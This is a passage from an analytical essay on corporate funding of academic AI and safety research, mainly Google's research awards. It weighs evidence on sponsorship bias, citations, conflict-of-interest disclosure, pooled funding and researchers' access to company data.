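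The innocent explanation seems more likely, because distraction in O'Connor and Freeborn's sense is deliberate and there is no public evidence that Google chose these topics to protect its products. The proposals Google rejected would be better evidence of its motive than the ones it funded. Still, O'Connor and Freeborn point out that a lopsided body of research can mislead people by accident, and the result of the worked example doesn't depend on the company's motive.

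### Why safety research needs other funders

In *The case for independent AI safety funding*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which makes AI safety grants, argues that AI companies have reasons to play down catastrophic risks, overrate their ability to control them, and prefer solutions that help their own finances. It says researchers outside the companies may find it easier to say that a company is acting irresponsibly. The fund also argues that companies favour research that suits their strengths, such as testing large models for dangerous capabilities, and neglect alignment theory, robustness to attack and detailed study of how small models work.

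The fund has an interest in this conclusion, and its list of neglected subjects is only partly convincing. Google has paid for academic work on robustness, and Google DeepMind's 2026 call on multi-agent safety covers several problems with no obvious commercial payoff. The fund's point about incentives is more persuasive, because safety research may find that a company should delay or withdraw a profitable product, and a company has little reason to look for that result.

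Dietterich saw no problem of control in research on making AI systems more robust, secure and easier to understand, because companies, universities and governments all want such systems. He was more worried about questions of power, such as who gains and who loses when companies deploy AI on a massive scale. On those questions, he wanted academic research to act as a counterweight to industry, with steady funding from governments and foundations. Much alignment research is of the first kind, but research on whether a company's precautions are adequate is not.

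Independent funding is scarce in some of these areas. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that US federal grants for research on misinformation and disinformation totaled $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration, while Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024. Most of Meta's spending presumably went on building products, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but even 1% of Meta's figure would exceed the federal total.

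Bak-Coleman and colleagues nevertheless reject an "absolute firewall" between companies and universities, because working with companies can give researchers data they could not get elsewhere and help their ideas reach products. O'Connor and Freeborn want more separation where a company's interests conflict with public health. They suggest that public bodies could collect companies' money and decide which scientists receive it. These bodies would have to resist lobbying by the companies, and if they simply rewarded long publication lists, they would favour the researchers whom companies had already helped.

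## What the evidence shows about influence and safeguards

Drug companies have paid for university research for decades, so medicine has the best evidence on whether a sponsor's money affects what researchers conclude. Sponsored studies in medicine favour the sponsor, but it is much less clear how far this applies to a $60,000 gift to a computer scientist.

### Findings

The main source is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research. It covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every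 100 sponsored ones would. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment. Sloppy methods therefore don't explain this sponsorship bias. But the sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their results less often.

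The degree of company involvement may matter too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) covered 409 prominent trials with company funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that companies paid for alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. This difference may arise simply because companies pay in full for the trials they expect to succeed.

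Medicine is unusually easy to study in this way. As *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains, most trial reports declare their funding, and trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine. A drug trial also has an obvious good result for the sponsor, while most projects Google funds don't. It is hard to say, for example, which finding about scam reporting in the Pacific would favour Google. A drug company may also help design the trial and analyse the data, which gives it more control than Google gets from a gift.

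The 27% figure therefore can't be applied to Google's awards. The closest equivalent to a drug trial is a test, like Khorramrouz and Levy's, that compares Google's model with its competitors, and too few recipients have published such tests to measure a bias.

Research on technology offers examples of how much discretion researchers have in deciding which results count as significant. In their 2025 article, Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare two sets of studies involving Meta. When Meta's own researchers tested whether Facebook improved well-being, they counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.1. A later project by Meta and academics, on the 2020 US election, used a stricter test that corrected for the number of comparisons. In that project, people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015, but the corrected value was 0.076, so the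 result didn't count as significant, though it would have under the looser standard.

The election study was right to correct for multiple comparisons. The problem is that the standard was looser when the result would make Meta look good. But Meta ran or helped to run both projects, so it had far more control than a donor has.

### Citations and choice of topics

Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and identified each paper's funders from its acknowledgements. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are a lower bound because some authors forget to name their funders.

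Gnewuch and colleagues also report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers.

| Funding acknowledged | Papers, 2018–2022 | Citations needed to count as highly cited | Share highly cited | Median citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 570 | 12% | 86 |
| Public or nonprofit only | 25,190 | 893 | 4% | 44 |
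| None | 19,820 | 380 | 2% | 10 |

The percentages exaggerate the gap because the three groups have different thresholds. The thresholds come from the h5-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* of a group's papers from the past five years have at least *h* citations each. The index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so a small group gets a higher percentage than a large group of equal quality.

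The size of this effect depends on how citations are distributed among the papers. Suppose doubling the citation threshold cuts the number of papers above it to a quarter, which is fairly typical. A random sample of 4,801 papers from the public and nonprofit group would then have an index of about 514, or 11% of the sample. That is nearly the company figure, whereas the full group's index is 4% of its papers.

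The medians are a better guide, and company-funded papers still have much higher medians. But companies choose whom to fund, and Google's winners, chosen partly for their record, would probably attract more citations than average even without the money. Company money may also go to fashionable subjects, or come with computing power and well-known co-authors. The data don't separate these explanations from an effect of the money itself.

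The evidence that funding narrows the choice of topics is even weaker. In company-funded papers, 77% of citations went to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for unfunded papers. These differences are small and could also come from selection.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) looked more directly at neglected subjects. It covered 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% of the corporate papers and 6% of the academic papers dealt with high-stakes risks from AI systems already in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and errors in medicine or finance.

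This comparison sorts papers by the authors' employers and ignores their grants. A Berkeley professor with a Google award counts as academic, so the figures can't show whether Google's money influences anyone. The gap between the groups is small, though, and if profit were the only reason for the neglect, university researchers should have done much more of this work. Strauss and colleagues suggest that academics' lack of access to the data is another reason.

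The best evidence of a skew in topics comes from research on social media. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, studied 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. Authors with ties to technology companies were over-represented in work on people sharing misinformation and scarce in work on how the platforms themselves behave, as critics of industry funding would predict. But this pattern could reflect either industrial selection or a change in researchers' own priorities, and the study can't separate the two.

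### How common the ties are

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, an early and widely cited study, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) checked the websites and CVs of 267 computer science research professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had at some point received a grant or award from at least one of 14 large technology companies. The figure rose to 84% when they also counted past employment and support during graduate school.

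The 52% is uncertain because Abdalla and Abdalla could not classify the other 118 professors. The true share could be anywhere from 29%, if none of those professors had company money, to 73%, if all of them had. They also counted one small award from ten years earlier the same as continuous support. The four departments are among the richest and most prominent in the field, so the result is weak evidence about a typical university.

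Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found that 28% of 58,687 papers about language technology had at least one author with a company affiliation, as did more than a third of those from 2024. They counted employers, so a professor whose only tie to a company was a gift from Google would not count as affiliated.

The 2026 study of social media research is closer to what is needed. In it, a paper counts as tied to industry if any author had recently received funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, worked for one of them, or written a paper with their employees. By this measure, 49% of papers had ties, but only 21% of individual authors did. The ties were also concentrated, with the top 10% of authors accounting for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration.

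### When public money falls

Defenders of company grants can reasonably ask whether the research would happen without the grants. Babina, He and colleagues (2023) studied a related question in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, using grant records from 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. They followed researchers whose narrow field suddenly lost at least 40% of its federal funding, and compared them with researchers whose fields had no such loss.

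Private funding rose by 29% in fields that received any, but the researchers' total funding still fell by 14% and their publications by about 15%. The lost papers tended to be the more basic and more highly cited ones. The researchers became roughly twice as likely to be named on a patent, though the extra patents were of lower quality.

Babina and colleagues think contracts explain much of the change, because companies often demand rights to the results. More than 40% of the patents that went to private firms went to the firm that had funded the research. Google's gifts should therefore do less than such contracts to turn open research into private property. The publication figures come from PubMed, a medical database, and may not hold for computer science.

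The shortfall in money is harder to avoid. Times Higher Education's *‘Chilling effect’ of Trump science cuts* (2026) reports a White House proposal to halve the National Science Foundation's budget to $4.8 billion, after Congress rejected similar cuts the year before. Even the reduced budget would be about a thousand times what the Research Scholar Program awarded in an average year. Google could save individual projects, but gifts on anything like the program's scale couldn't replace the agency's funding.

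Company funding can also give governments an excuse to spend less. In 2004 the US government cut the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million. Babina and colleagues note that one of the government's reasons was that companies were funding more university research.

### Disclosure

In July 2026, philosophers of science Craig Callender of UC San Diego and Cailin O'Connor of UC Irvine published an open letter asking philosophy journals to require conflict-of-interest disclosure. Their list of relevant ties, quoted in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications* (2026), would clearly cover a Google award. It includes grants, consulting, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with company employees.

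O'Connor told *Science* that ties between philosophers and companies have multiplied in the past five years, according to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026). In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (2026), O'Connor and Callender describe the field's norms for disclosing these ties as "basically non-existent". O'Connor also co-wrote *Industrial Distraction* and both articles by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, so these sources should not be counted as independent.

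Victor Kumar, a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI and takes no money from the industry, agreed that journals should require funding disclosures. But in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, Kumar (2026) argued that the letter focused on the smaller bias. Kumar wrote that most work in AI ethics is already critical of AI, partly because journals prefer to publish criticism and funders want to hear about problems. In Kumar's view, a few industry-funded enthusiasts would make the literature less lopsided. Kumar also feared that disclosure would lead to tougher measures, such as bans on industry-funded papers.

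Callender replied that a small share of biased work can do great harm. Public and nonprofit funders paid for most of the research that linked smoking to lung cancer, yet the tobacco industry still delayed action. A handful of scientists had a similarly large effect on public doubt about climate change. Callender added that the letter asked for transparency and did not ask anyone to cut ties.

Kumar and Callender could both be right. Kumar describes the average AI ethics paper, while Callender worries about the few papers a company might show legislators. For AI safety policy, Callender's concern seems more important, because a legislator who wants a reason to wait needs only one respectable article.

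*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a 2024 article in which 17 authors argued that governments should demand strong evidence before adopting far-reaching AI rules. Five of them, including a vice-president at Meta and several founders of AI companies, had company affiliations that the article did not list. The article later gained a note that some affiliations were missing, but the note did not name them. The argument may still be right, but readers would want to know about these affiliations, which were much stronger ties than a one-year gift.

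Disclosure only helps if researchers do it. In the 2026 study of social media research, only 20% of papers disclosed ties to industry, less than half the share that had them. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties. Some of those authors may have thought that an old grant or a coauthored paper was irrelevant, and journals differ on how far back disclosures must go. The published papers disclosed none of the ties the study found among editors.

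Gifts are especially easy to miss. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academic editors and found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them. Google accounted for about a third of the missing years. The sample was small, but it suggests that counts based on public records are far too low.

US federal disclosure rules don't close the gap. The National Institutes of Health, for example, has asked grant applicants to list their other research support but has exempted gifts, defined as resources given with no expectation of anything in return, including specific research. A Google award is hard to classify under that definition because Google imposes no duties on winners but chooses them based on a specific proposal. Applicants also send these lists to the agency, so readers of their papers never see them.

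California is stricter in one respect. Its public universities must ask a professor about personal financial interests in a company before accepting the company's research money, even when the money is a gift earmarked for that professor. This can reveal shares or consulting fees, but it doesn't disclose the gift itself to readers.

Conferences could do more with little effort. As of early 2025, the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the leading conferences on language technology, did not require a conflict-of-interest statement. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a simple statement or checkbox when authors submit a paper. Google publishes the names of its award winners, so organisers could check the answers against its lists.

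Even full disclosure would not remove the bias. Most clinical trials declare their funding, yet Cochrane found that sponsored trials favoured the sponsor. Abdalla and Abdalla therefore prefer to end or severely limit financial relationships between companies and academics. That would remove the incentive, but the evidence on federal cuts suggests that some good research would be lost along with the money.

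### Pooled funding

Pooled funding could let researchers accept corporate money while depending less on any single company. Whether it works depends mostly on who chooses the projects.

Having several funders did not protect tobacco research from industry influence, because the funders all wanted the same answer and their lawyers could veto proposals. Cigarette companies jointly funded a body later called the Council for Tobacco Research, which had distinguished scientists on its advisory board. By 1986 it claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. But Abdalla and Abdalla report that lawyers usually decided what to fund, and that they refused proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco.

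By contrast, Amazon had no part in selecting the winners of a $20 million programme on fairness in AI that it funded jointly with the National Science Foundation. The agency ran the review, so Amazon could not block a proposal it disliked. Amazon still had some influence over the subject because it could decide which programme to support.

Some pools fall between these two, such as the 2026 call on multi-agent safety, in which one funder may pay for a project and set its own conditions. A company's refusal to pay is harmless if another funder can step in, but it is a veto if the company can keep the proposal off the shortlist or if nobody else has enough money. The organisers should publish which of these applies and name the people who score the proposals.

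If a pool were made up only of AI companies, competitors might pay for research that embarrassed one another, but they could all dislike a study that supported costly regulation. Public agencies or foundations would need enough of the money and votes to fund that study anyway.

### Access to models and data

Neither disclosure nor pooled funding gives an academic access to a company's models and data. Khorramrouz and Levy could test Gemini by sending it prompts, as any customer can. A study of how often real users receive dangerous advice would need conversation logs or incident reports. Strauss and colleagues list these among the data that companies keep private, and they want companies to give outside researchers structured access, with legal protection for those that take part.

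Voluntary access also has problems. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a Meta programme whose researchers waited almost two years for data. After several papers came out, they learned that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. There is no sign that Meta omitted them on purpose, but outsiders had no way to check the data. In the later election project, Meta had to approve every experimental design.

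A company that gives researchers free access to its models and data can also withdraw it, which gives them one more reason to stay on good terms with the company. For some professors, this access could matter more than a $100,000 gift, because other funders can replace the money but not the data. O'Connor and Callender were right to include such access in their list of ties.

### A study of Google's own awards

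Google could help settle part of the argument by letting independent researchers compare applicants whose proposals scored just above the cutoff for an award with those whose proposals scored just below it. The two groups should be much alike, so later differences between them would probably come from the award. Researchers could count each group's papers and citations, and ask readers who don't know who won to judge how critical the papers are of Google.

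This comparison would avoid the problem that undermines the citation studies, because Google's reviewers would have rated both groups about equally. It would require the review scores and the names of unsuccessful applicants, which only Google has. Google would also need to have followed the scores fairly closely. If staff often promoted lower-scoring proposals because they liked the topic, the comparison would be much less reliable.

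The number of awards is a more serious limit, because the study could detect a large effect but would probably miss a small one. If 30% of the professors just below the cutoff published something critical of Google within three years, detecting a fall to 15% among the winners would take at least 120 professors on each side of the cutoff under the usual statistical standards, and detecting a fall to 25% would take about 1,250. Google funded roughly 550 projects through its two main programs between 2021 and 2025, and only some of the winners were near the cutoff.

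The comparison could also understate the pressure on researchers. Professors who narrowly miss an award may apply again, so they too have a reason not to annoy Google. If they held back as much as the winners did, the comparison would show no effect. It also wouldn't cover professors who never applied because their questions didn't fit Google's topics.
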